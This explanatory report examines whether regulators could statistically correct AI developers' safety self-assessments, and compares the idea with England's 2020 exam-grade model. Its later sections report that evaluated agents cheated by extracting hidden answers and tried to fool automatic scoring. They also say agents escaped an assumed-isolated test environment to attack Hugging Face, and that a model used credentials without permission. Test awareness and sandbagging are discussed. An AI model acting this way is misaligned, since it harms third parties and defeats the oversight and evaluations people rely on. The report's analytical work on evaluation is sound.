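# Correcting AI developers' safety self-assessments with statistics, and the lesson of the 2020 exam grades

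## What AI developers report about their own safety, and what correcting it would mean

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The companies mostly run these tests and publish the results themselves. They benefit when the results look reassuring, because an alarming result can delay a release or oblige the company to pay for stronger safeguards. A self-assessment is a judgement of quality or safety made by the party that gains from a good result. California, New York and the European Union now require self-assessments from AI developers, and officials in each must decide how far to believe them.

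Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored 48 out of 100 on a test of danger, where a score of 55 would trigger stronger safeguards. Outside testers have re-examined several of the developer's earlier models and found scores about 10 points higher than the developer had reported. The regulator can accept the 48 and let the model go on sale as it is, or treat the score as a 58 and require the stronger safeguards. The second option is a statistical correction, in which the regulator adjusts a new report based on how much past reports overstated safety. The idea is difficult largely because nobody has found a mistake in the new report itself.

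### How a safety evaluation works

A safety evaluation tests indirectly whether a model is dangerous. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes four steps. Evaluators first list the ways a model could cause harm, then design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful acts, then try to get the model to complete those tasks. Finally, if the model succeeds, the company takes an action fixed beforehand, such as withholding the model or pausing its training until the risk is dealt with. If the model fails, the company infers that it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to release.

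A model's failure on a test is good evidence that it lacks an ability only if evaluators tried hard to bring that ability out. What a model can do depends on the tools, instructions and extra training it gets, and with too little of these it will fail at things it could have done. This is called under-elicitation, and it makes a model look less dangerous than it is. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions models that failed for mundane reasons, such as lacking a crucial tool, giving up too early or putting the answer in the wrong format. Users can fix all of these problems once the model is on sale. The essay's examples are, by its own account, cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis.

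Barnett and Thiergart point to other assumptions that can fail even when elicitation is perfect. One is that the evaluators have thought of every route to harm. Another is that a model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous thing some other way. A statistical correction does not address these assumptions. An outside tester who repeats the same proxy task with more effort will find out whether the score was too low, but not whether the task was the right one.

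Developers report on safety in two kinds of document. A safety framework covers all of a company's models and sets out in advance which abilities count as dangerous, at what level, and what the company will do when a model reaches that level. The best-known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A system card, or model card, is published with a single model and describes the tests the developer ran, the results and the safeguards. In the example above, the 55 comes from the framework and the 48 from the system card.

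### What developers must publish or report

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime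 without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

When a large developer releases a new model, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer can include these in a system card. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them.

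Two details of the section matter most for a correction. It requires summaries, so a developer can comply without publishing the scores a regulator would need to calculate one. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Because the prohibition is aimed at deception, a developer whose test results are consistently 10 points too low through honest and ordinary under-elicitation would probably break no rule.

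New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which contains the text, repeats California's thresholds, framework and transparency report almost word for word, including the exemption for good faith. It is stricter on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and to share the scheme's running costs. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The office may also add reporting requirements by rule, so it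 could require more than summaries.

The European Union requires more. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission is reviewing this threshold, according to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Article 55 of the Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers of such models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. They must evaluate a model before it first goes on the market, but the European Commission's *Recital 114* allows "internal or independent external testing", so they may still do the testing themselves.

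Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or in another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires a developer that signs up to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on sale. The report contains all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, an account of how the developer elicited the model's abilities, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Of the three regimes, this one comes closest to giving a regulator the information needed to correct a developer's self-assessment.

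### Which way a flattering report errs

Inflation is the average amount by which self-assessments are more favourable than a trusted independent measurement. In AI safety, an inflated score is often too low rather than too high. A developer wants a high score when advertising its model's knowledge of biology, but a low one when showing that the model cannot help anyone make a pathogen. With 10 points of inflation in each, the developer might report 80 for knowledge where an independent tester finds 70, and 48 for danger where the tester finds 58, so a correction would lower the first score and raise the second.

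The incentives also differ. Under-elicitation on an advertised test costs the developer sales, so its engineers have good reason to look for a formatting error. On a danger test, the same error makes the product look safer, so they have less reason to look for it. Evidence about one kind of score therefore does not easily transfer to the other. Epoch AI, a research group, re-ran a science test on models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that developers' reported scores mostly matched its own, but developers want to do well on that test.

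### Three faults in a report

A report can be wrong through random error, which makes results too high or too low by chance. It can have a constant lean, which pushes every result the same way by about the same amount. Or the developer can report selectively, publishing only the results that suit it. The invented figures below show four models on a danger test where a score of 55 triggers stronger safeguards. Each of the last three columns shows what a developer would publish if its reports had only one of these faults.

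| Model | Independent measurement | Random error | Constant lean | Selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 38 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 32 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 56 | 40 | no figure |
| D | 60 | 54 | 50 | no figure |
| Average gap | | 0 | 10 too low | 0 where published |

Only model D is actually over the line. The developer with a constant lean reports it at 50, comfortably under, but a regulator who knows about the lean can add 10 points to every reported danger score and recover all four true values. This correction doesn't work for random error, because the average gap is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. The regulator still raises a false alarm over C and lets D through. More testing helps, since chance errors tend to cancel out over repeated runs.

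Selective reporting also defeats the arithmetic, because every published figure can be correct while the model that matters has no figure to adjust. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Alibaba published only basic safety tests of Qwen-2.5 with its safeguards already in place, and that DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for R1. A developer can also run one test many times and publish only the lowest score. This produces a gap, but its size depends on how many runs the developer discarded, which may vary between models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have reason to disclose selectively, and recommends outside audits, checks by the platforms that host models, and independent benchmarks.

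Real reports mix all three faults. A correction can remove the constant part of the mixture, provided that it stays constant.

### What a correction would need

The second column of the table contains verified results, which are independent measurements of what the developer reported. They show how far each report was off, and a regulator can't calculate a correction without some of them. Once it has a few, it can compare them with the earlier reports to form a prior, meaning what it expects of a new report before reading it. In the opening example, the prior is that this developer's danger scores run about 10 points low.

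That expectation is more reliable when more checked reports support it. If the 10-point gap comes from only two checked reports, and developers' reports generally run 4 points low, some of that gap may be due to chance. Statisticians handle this with shrinkage, which moves an estimate towards the average of similar cases, and moves it further when there is less data. With two checked reports, a regulator might add 6 points to the developer's reported 48, which puts the new model at 54, just under the trigger. With twenty checked reports showing the same gap, the regulator would add something much nearer to 10, and the model would be over the trigger.

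Applying such adjustments to every developer is a form of standardisation, which means adjusting assessments so that the same result means the same thing whoever gave it. Two models that both score 48 are not equally safe if one developer tested thoroughly and the other carelessly, and standardisation would give them different scores.

No AI regulator appears to correct developers' safety self-assessments statistically, and nobody appears to have proposed it in this form. The nearest existing rule is in the EU's code, which requires developers to apply a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainties including possible under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A statistical correction would rest on the same reasoning, but the code leaves the choice of margin to the developer, whose reports may be biased.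 The developer then applies the margin and explains its choice to the AI Office.

Other proposals would supply some of what a correction needs. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, suggests that a company's testing team should see one set of results and then try to predict a second. The accuracy of those predictions would show how much to trust the team's evaluations, but the reported scores would not change. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a public registry that gives every claim in a system card its own identifier, so that later audits can revise it. Such a registry would pair reports with verified results. Estimating how inflated the reports are requires these pairs, and few exist now. Barnett and Thiergart, writing about forecasts of future models' capabilities, observed that evaluators had no track record yet, and that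 there may be too few generations of models to build one before the models become dangerous.

Most writers on the subject would rather measure again than adjust the reported results. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the government respond to a report by asking for more information, or by requesting or running further evaluations. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach behind SB 53 as relying on companies to disclose their evidence and on government bodies to verify it. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls for shared standard tests and cites Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later.

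A new measurement is better than an adjusted old one if a regulator can get it in time. Correction is for reported results that nobody will re-test before the regulator has to decide. For those results, a few audits of earlier models may be the only outside evidence.

### The 2020 exam grades as a comparison

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, tried a correction of this kind across the whole country in 2020, after the government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Each school and college submitted a centre assessment grade for every student, the grade it thought the student would most likely have got. Overall, these were more generous than the results of earlier years. Ofqual replaced most of them using the Direct Centre Performance model, which set each school's grade distribution from its past results and its students' earlier attainment. Within days of publishing the A-level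 grades, Ofqual withdrew them amid public anger. Like the AI case, the episode involved assessors who gain from a good result, a regulator with a record of past outcomes, and a correction that changed decisions about people who had made no individual error. It also makes it possible to separate accuracy from perceived fairness, which is whether those affected and the public regard a decision as fair. The comparison is inexact in two ways. Ofqual had years of exam results from thousands of schools, while the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. And the students whose grades fell had not written the estimates, whereas an AI developer would be marked down because of its own earlier reports.

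## How far developers' reports differ from independent tests

The most direct evidence on inflation comes from Epoch AI. For each of eight developers, Epoch took the best model it had tested and compared its score with the one the developer had reported. The test, GPQA Diamond, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts get right and most other people get wrong. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The standard error is roughly how far Epoch's figure would move by chance if it ran the test again.

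| Model | Developer's figure | Epoch's figure | Gap | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
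| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

No gap was statistically significant, meaning that each was small enough to be due to chance, and Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. For the Mistral row, Epoch used a third party's result that the company endorsed, because Mistral had published no figure.

Epoch's test could have caught only a large exaggeration. A gap has to reach nearly two standard errors, here about 4 to 6 points, to count as significant, so a developer that always reported 2 points too high would pass. Six of the eight reported figures were above Epoch's, and pooling the gaps might reveal a small bias that eight separate tests would miss. The data also cover only one model per developer, from 2023 to 2025, and only one test, GPQA, of an ability that developers like to advertise. Because GPQA is public,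 a developer that invented a score would probably be found out within days, but detection would be much less likely for a test of dangerous abilities that only the developer can run.

### Accurate scores on favourable tests

A developer can report every score correctly and still make its model look better than it is by choosing which tests to report. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), measured this effect in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond result. On the tests DeepSeek reported, the model looked about as capable as leading American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

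CAISI had committed to its nine tests beforehand, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Two of the tests were not public. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 90% against 91% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but on PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, it scored 44% against 60%. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests or accidentally train it on leaked questions, and either would produce this pattern even if every reported score were accurate. CAISI is part of the US government and was testing a Chinese competitor, so it had some stake in the result, but the early commitment limits how much that could have affected the result.

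CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the same kind of gap for another Chinese model. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's scores, on science and mathematics, but in CAISI's tests GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

Z.ai reported nothing on GLM-5.2's cyberattack ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. When CAISI tested these, the model agreed to all ten tasks that involved developing a software attack, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. It was also probably the hardest to hijack of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Z.ai had therefore left out a good result along with the bad ones, so a regulator can't safely treat a missing figure as a concealed failure.

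Gaps of this kind are common in other areas of safety. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a 2025 study, scored how much detail providers give about the social effects of their models. 01.AI, Ai2 and Z.ai all averaged zero for detail on how well their models perform for different groups.

Developers also draw conclusions that their scores don't support. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) found that a high GPQA score largely supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences. It doesn't support the claim, which some developers have made, that the model reasons like a graduate in general. Adjusting the score wouldn't correct this error, because the score itself is accurate.

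### Results on danger and safeguards

Nobody appears to have published a table like Epoch's for danger tests. One obstacle is that companies test different things. A model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, or because the developer trained it to refuse and added filters that block its answers. A low score with these safeguards on doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got round them, and tests with the safeguards off don't show whether they work.

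Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that companies rarely tested their models both with and without safeguards. In a later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, the same researchers credited OpenAI with doing so for o1. Anthropic had reported only on versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused requests, and Google only on Gemini 1.5 with safeguards in place. Meta said it had detected no "meaningful uplift" to malicious actors from Llama 3.1, but reported little else.

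To show what is lost, the researchers then ran a small test of four models, using questions about hazardous chemistry and the same questions rewritten as requests that someone building a weapon might make. GPT-4o and o1 had the most knowledge, each answering 70–75% of the questions correctly. A regulator who saw only those scores would have rated the two about equally dangerous, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. These models are now old, and disclosure has improved since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers both dangerous abilities and safeguards at length, and includes results from several outside testers.

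Even with that much disclosure, inflation is hard to calculate. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, responded safely to 94.3% of prompts in its most severe biology category, before any filters. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a refusal rate of 66% on high-risk biology prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models. The 28-point gap cannot simply be called inflation, because the two organisations used different prompts and counted different things, since a model can respond safely without refusing.

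In cybersecurity, the outside results broadly agreed with OpenAI's and supported its rating, though they come from summaries in OpenAI's own card. The company rated GPT-5.6 "High" but not "Critical", its top level, because in testing the models could not complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. Irregular, a security firm, found that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges involving undiscovered flaws in current software and hardware but still struggled with hardened targets. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute judged that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once inside them.

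An independent measurement can also be too uncertain to check a developer's report against. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the length of software task that Sol could complete half the time, measured by the hours a skilled human would need. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers. When METR (2026) counted cheating as failure, its usual method, the estimate was about 11 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement, but it relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it, so a regulator could not treat that conclusion as fully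 independent of OpenAI's self-assessment.

METR has also reviewed developers' arguments rather than measuring their models. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by two of the company's models was "very low but not negligible". In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version. METR was more critical when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about AI that automates AI research. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had relied on staff surveys, which rarely give well-calibrated answers, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

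Reviews like these can find bad arguments, and METR expected Anthropic to revise both 2026 reports. But the reviews don't produce a number to compare with the developer's, so they contribute little to an estimate of inflation. They are also optional. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not.

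Some verified results exist but remain unpublished. In an opinion article for Just Security, a former US State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government.

### Under-elicitation and test awareness

A developer can honestly get a reassuring result from a weak test, because scores depend on how the test is set up. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by the model's developer, Z.ai, that did little more than tell the model how to lay out its answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, a bigger difference than any gap in Epoch's table. Z.ai was advertising its model's mathematics and had found a prompt that raised the scores, but a developer testing for danger may never look for an equivalent.

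Outside testers can also fail to bring out a model's full abilities. CAISI noted that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and computing budgets. A low outside score would make an honest developer seem to have exaggerated an ability it advertises, but on a test for dangerous abilities it would make a careless developer look accurate, because both scores would be too low. An outside score on a danger test is therefore a minimum estimate of the model's ability, and a regulator who treated it as the verified result would tend to underestimate how much developers overstate safety.

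A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. This problem, called test awareness, can make a developer's results too favourable even if its staff did everything properly. Evaluators look for it mainly by reading the model's written reasoning. In the UK institute's tests of whether Sol would sabotage safety research, the model showed test awareness in 3.2% of ordinary runs and 9% of runs that began with sabotage already under way. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Sol mentioned in 16% of samples that its alignment might be under evaluation, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

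That fall may not be an improvement. Apollo pointed out that Sol might notice tests less often, or might notice them just as often without mentioning them in its reasoning. The evidence was more reassuring on the related worry that a model might deliberately do badly to hide an ability. When Apollo gave Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly, Sol's accuracy did not drop.

To avoid the artificial look of a test, OpenAI took real past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write the final reply in each, and counted how often the reply broke a rule. It checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 in the same way and comparing the simulated rates with that model's actual rates. The simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misbehaviour such as misreporting completed work.

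This seems to be the closest any developer has come to the record a correction would need, which is a series of forecasts, each paired with its outcome. But OpenAI could not fairly compare the forecasts in its GPT-5.5 system card with what happened, because it had since changed its simulation method too much. The company wrote that it would prioritize such a check in future cards. To keep a record of this kind, a regulator would have to require developers to keep running their old methods alongside the new ones.

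### The Hugging Face break-in

Incidents can also be a check on a self-assessment. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI had given these agents difficult hacking exercises in what it believed was an isolated environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents set up their main message board on the evening of 8 July, OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card on 9 July, and the agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July.

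The card said Sol could not carry out "autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets", which seems to conflict with what happened within days, when OpenAI's agents took over servers at Hugging Face with no human directing them. But most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Redwood Research (2026), which investigated alongside METR, attributed roughly 5% of the activity to Sol. Hugging Face also may not have been as hard a target as the web browsers in OpenAI's tests. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) accepted that the models' "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". It did not raise its rating, and on 6 August its *GPT-5.6* (2026) update gave new versions of Sol and Luna, a smaller model, the same "High" rating for cybersecurity.

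METR found that the agents also achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. A test that scores each agent separately would miss this, however carefully the developer ran it.

The card's account of the model's behaviour was better. OpenAI had warned that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended, and gave examples, including one in which Sol found and used login credentials without permission. OpenAI added that "absolute rates remain low", which may well have been true. But it had launched tens of thousands of agents in the hacking exercises, and at that scale even rare misbehaviour can lead to a serious incident.

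The event casts most doubt on what outsiders believed about OpenAI's monitoring. In its June report on Sol, METR had called it reassuring that OpenAI detected and disclosed the model's misbehaviour, and had cited the company's extensive monitoring of models in internal use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later revealed that the monitors had not been running on the evaluations in question. OpenAI estimated that running them would have given its security team more than a day's warning. In late May, one team had already noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know what that finding meant. A company can publish an over-favourable assessment simply because a warning never reached the people who needed it.

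The safeguards were off for a good reason, to find out the most the models could do. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A test designed to bring out a model's full abilities can therefore be riskier to run than the finished product is to use, and a system card that focuses on the product may not reflect that risk.

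Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach on 21 July, a day after describing a separate case in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the website GitHub. OpenAI's first explanation, that the agents were after the answers to the exercises, was incomplete. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

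An agreement with OpenAI limited METR's investigation to certain questions, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. Outside checks also go out of date quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had assessed the risk from agents used inside OpenAI and three other companies, but its assessment period ended on 16 March, and the training runs that led to the incident began in May.

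The incident is a difficult case for a statistical correction. The prototype had no system card, so a regulator would have had no published score to adjust. The incident also doesn't show whether Sol's scores were too low or, if they were, by how many points.

### Which kinds of inflation are known

Researchers have measured inflation in developers' reported scores only for the abilities that developers advertise. On a public test with an agreed method, the inflation is small, perhaps a point or two and possibly zero. It is larger when the developer chooses the tests, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro it was equivalent to about six months of progress.

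Developers' danger scores are probably too low on average, but this is inferred rather than measured. Small changes in a test's set-up move scores by several points, and developers have less reason to look for changes that make a model seem more dangerous. This reasoning does not show how much too low the scores are, or whether some developers' scores are further off than others'. To find out, someone would have to re-run the same danger tests on several models from each developer, with greater effort and full access.

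The effect of test awareness is unknown, because evaluators can count only the cases in which a model's output shows it. The number of unfavourable results that developers never publish is also unknown. Regulators therefore do not yet have the data to replace the invented 10-point gap in the opening example with a real figure, whereas Ofqual had much more data for the 2020 exam grades.

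## How the 2020 model replaced teachers' grades

Ofqual used schools' past exam results to predict the spread of grades each school would have achieved in 2020, and the exam boards then awarded grades to fit the prediction.

The cancelled exams were mainly GCSEs, which students take at 16, and A-levels, which they take at 18 and which decide most university places. A-level grades run from A* to E, with U for a fail. On 31 March 2020 the education secretary told Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades as close as possible to that of earlier years. Ofqual therefore could not simply accept teachers' grades if they turned out to be generous.

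### What schools sent in

Schools and colleges submitted two judgements about each student in each subject, a centre assessment grade and a place in a rank order, according to the regulator Ofqual's own account, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Teachers ranked the students within each grade, and the exam boards joined these lists into one ranking for the whole subject.

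Two members of staff had to sign off the judgements, and the head had to declare them correct. Schools were not allowed to tell students or parents what they had decided, so that nobody could put pressure on the teachers. But the country was in lockdown, and Ofqual had no time to train teachers to a common standard. It later interviewed more than 50 staff and found that schools had worked in quite different ways. Some gave teachers the school's past results as a starting point. Others let teachers grade freely and then adjusted the grades towards past results, sometimes without showing teachers the grades the school submitted.

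### How generous the grades were

Ofqual expected teachers to overestimate grades. In earlier studies, about a third of teachers' estimates were too high, half were right and a sixth were too low. The errors could also be largest where a grade mattered most. Ofqual cites the GCSE English results of 332,300 students in 2011. Teachers estimated that 77.2% would get a grade C or above, but only 65.2% did, a gap of 12 percentage points, or about 40,000 students. The gap was 3.4 points at grade A and 1.5 at grade F. Many students were close to a C, and the grade mattered a lot to them and their schools. An AI developer whose model scores just below a trigger for stronger safeguards is in a similar position, so the amount by which it overstates safety may also vary with the score.

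The 2020 grades were generous at every level. The table shows the percentage of A-level entries at each grade or better, with the grades from Ofqual's model in the last row.

| | A* | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 exam results | 7.7 | 25.2 | 51.1 | 75.5 | 90.8 | 97.5 |
| 2020 centre assessment grades | 13.9 | 37.7 | 64.9 | 87.0 | 96.4 | 99.7 |
| 2020 grades from the model | 8.9 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 78.0 | 92.3 | 98.2 |

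If Ofqual had accepted the teachers' grades, the share of A*s would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9% and the share at B or above from 51.1% to about 65%. By comparison, the share at A or above had changed by one point between 2018 and 2019. These gaps do not strictly measure inflation, because there are no 2020 exam results to compare the teachers' grades with. Some schools may have had a better year. But the number of entries was fairly stable, and a national improvement of almost 14 points in the share at B or above in one year is not believable.

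Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed explained that they had predicted how each student would do on a good day. They knew that every year some students do badly, but couldn't tell which ones would. They also tended to be kind to students on an important borderline.

Some of this optimism follows from asking for each student's most likely grade. If ten students each have an 80% chance of a B and a 20% chance of a C, each student's most likely grade is a B. An honest teacher therefore submits ten Bs, although on average only eight of the students would have got one.

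### Why Ofqual trusted the rankings

A teacher can get every grade wrong and still rank the students correctly. Ofqual gave the example of six students whose teacher estimates A*, A, B, C, D and E, but who actually get A, B, C, D, E and U. Each estimate is one grade too high, but the ranking is accurate, so anyone who knew the correct spread of grades for the class could use the ranking to give every student the right grade.

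Ofqual had two kinds of evidence that teachers rank students well. Psychological research suggests that people are better at comparing two concrete things than at comparing one thing with an abstract standard, such as the idea of a grade B. In recent studies, teachers' estimates had correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 with actual grades, where 1 is perfect. Ofqual concluded that teachers could rank the students in their own classes with high accuracy.

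That conclusion goes somewhat beyond what the correlations show. If a study pools students from many schools, part of the correlation comes from the difference between strong and weak schools. This makes it weaker evidence of whether a teacher can correctly rank the 17th and 18th students in a year group, which is what the 2020 grades would depend on.

Unlike grades, rankings can't be inflated, because a school can't put every student first. But it can still favour some students over others. People worried that schools might protect their own students by giving low ranks to private candidates, who sit exams at a school without being taught there. Ofqual therefore left private candidates out of the main calculation and added them to the ranking afterwards, so that their position couldn't affect anyone else's grade.

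### Corrections that Ofqual rejected

The simplest correction would have lowered all schools' grades by the same amount. Suppose exams would have given 50% of students at each of two schools a B or above. One school reports 50% and the other 70%, so the average excess is 10 points. Subtracting 10 points from both leaves the first with 40% and the second with 60%. Ofqual judged this approach neither fair nor credible, because it would have rewarded the most optimistic schools. It would also have penalised schools that had already checked their grades against past results. A regulator that applied one average correction to every AI developer would have the same problem.

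At the other extreme, Ofqual could have predicted each student's A-level grade from their own GCSE results. The correlation between the two is only about 0.57 to 0.71, which is high enough to be useful for a group but too low to determine one student's grade. This method would also have overridden the teachers' rankings, and Ofqual thought it might amount to profiling.

Ofqual chose to use statistics to set how many of each grade a school received in a subject, and the teachers' ranking to decide which students got them. In a public consultation, 54% of respondents agreed that the statistics should carry more weight than the teachers' grades. Ofqual compared several models of this type on 2019 data and picked the Direct Centre Performance model, partly for its accuracy and partly because it was easier to run and explain.

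### The model step by step

The core of the model is one formula, which the exam boards applied separately to each grade in each subject at each school:

P = c + r(q − p)

Every percentage in the table means "this grade or better". The last column gives the values at grade B for the school in Ofqual's worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Grade B |
|---|---|---|
| c | Percentage of the school's students who reached this grade in recent years | 42.7% |
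| p | Percentage of those same past students who would have reached it if they had done as well as students nationally with similar GCSE results | 38.3% |
| q | The same national expectation, for the school's 2020 students | 43.7% |
| r | Proportion of students with usable GCSE records, in past years or in 2020, whichever is lower | 0.89 |
| P | Predicted percentage for 2020 | 47.5% |

The calculation starts from the school's own record, which for A-levels normally covered 2017 to 2019. In the example, 38 of 89 students got a B or better in those years, so c is 42.7%.

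The exam boards then measured how GCSE results related to A-level results across the country. They sorted past students into ten bands by average GCSE grade and counted the A-level grades each band had got in the subject. In the example subject, 94.5% of the top band got a B or better, compared with 56.1% of the third band and 4.1% of the bottom one.

These national rates give p and q. The school had nine past students in the top band, who would be expected to get about 8.5 grades of B or better. Adding up all ten bands gives 32.6 out of 85 students, so p is 38.3%. The 2020 students had somewhat better GCSE results, and the same calculation gives a q of 43.7%. The difference of 5.4 percentage points is the improvement the school should expect from a stronger intake.

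The exam boards then scaled this improvement down, because not every student had a GCSE record. Of the 35 students in 2020, 31 had one, or 89%. For past students the proportion was 96%. The lower figure is used as r, and the prediction becomes:

42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%

If no student had a GCSE record, r would be zero and the school would simply get its past results again.

Finally, the exam boards converted the percentages into numbers of students. In a class of 35, 47.5% is 16.6 students, which rounds to 17, so the 17 highest-ranked students got a B or better. The same calculation for the other grades gave A*s to the top three students, As to the next five and Bs to the nine after that.

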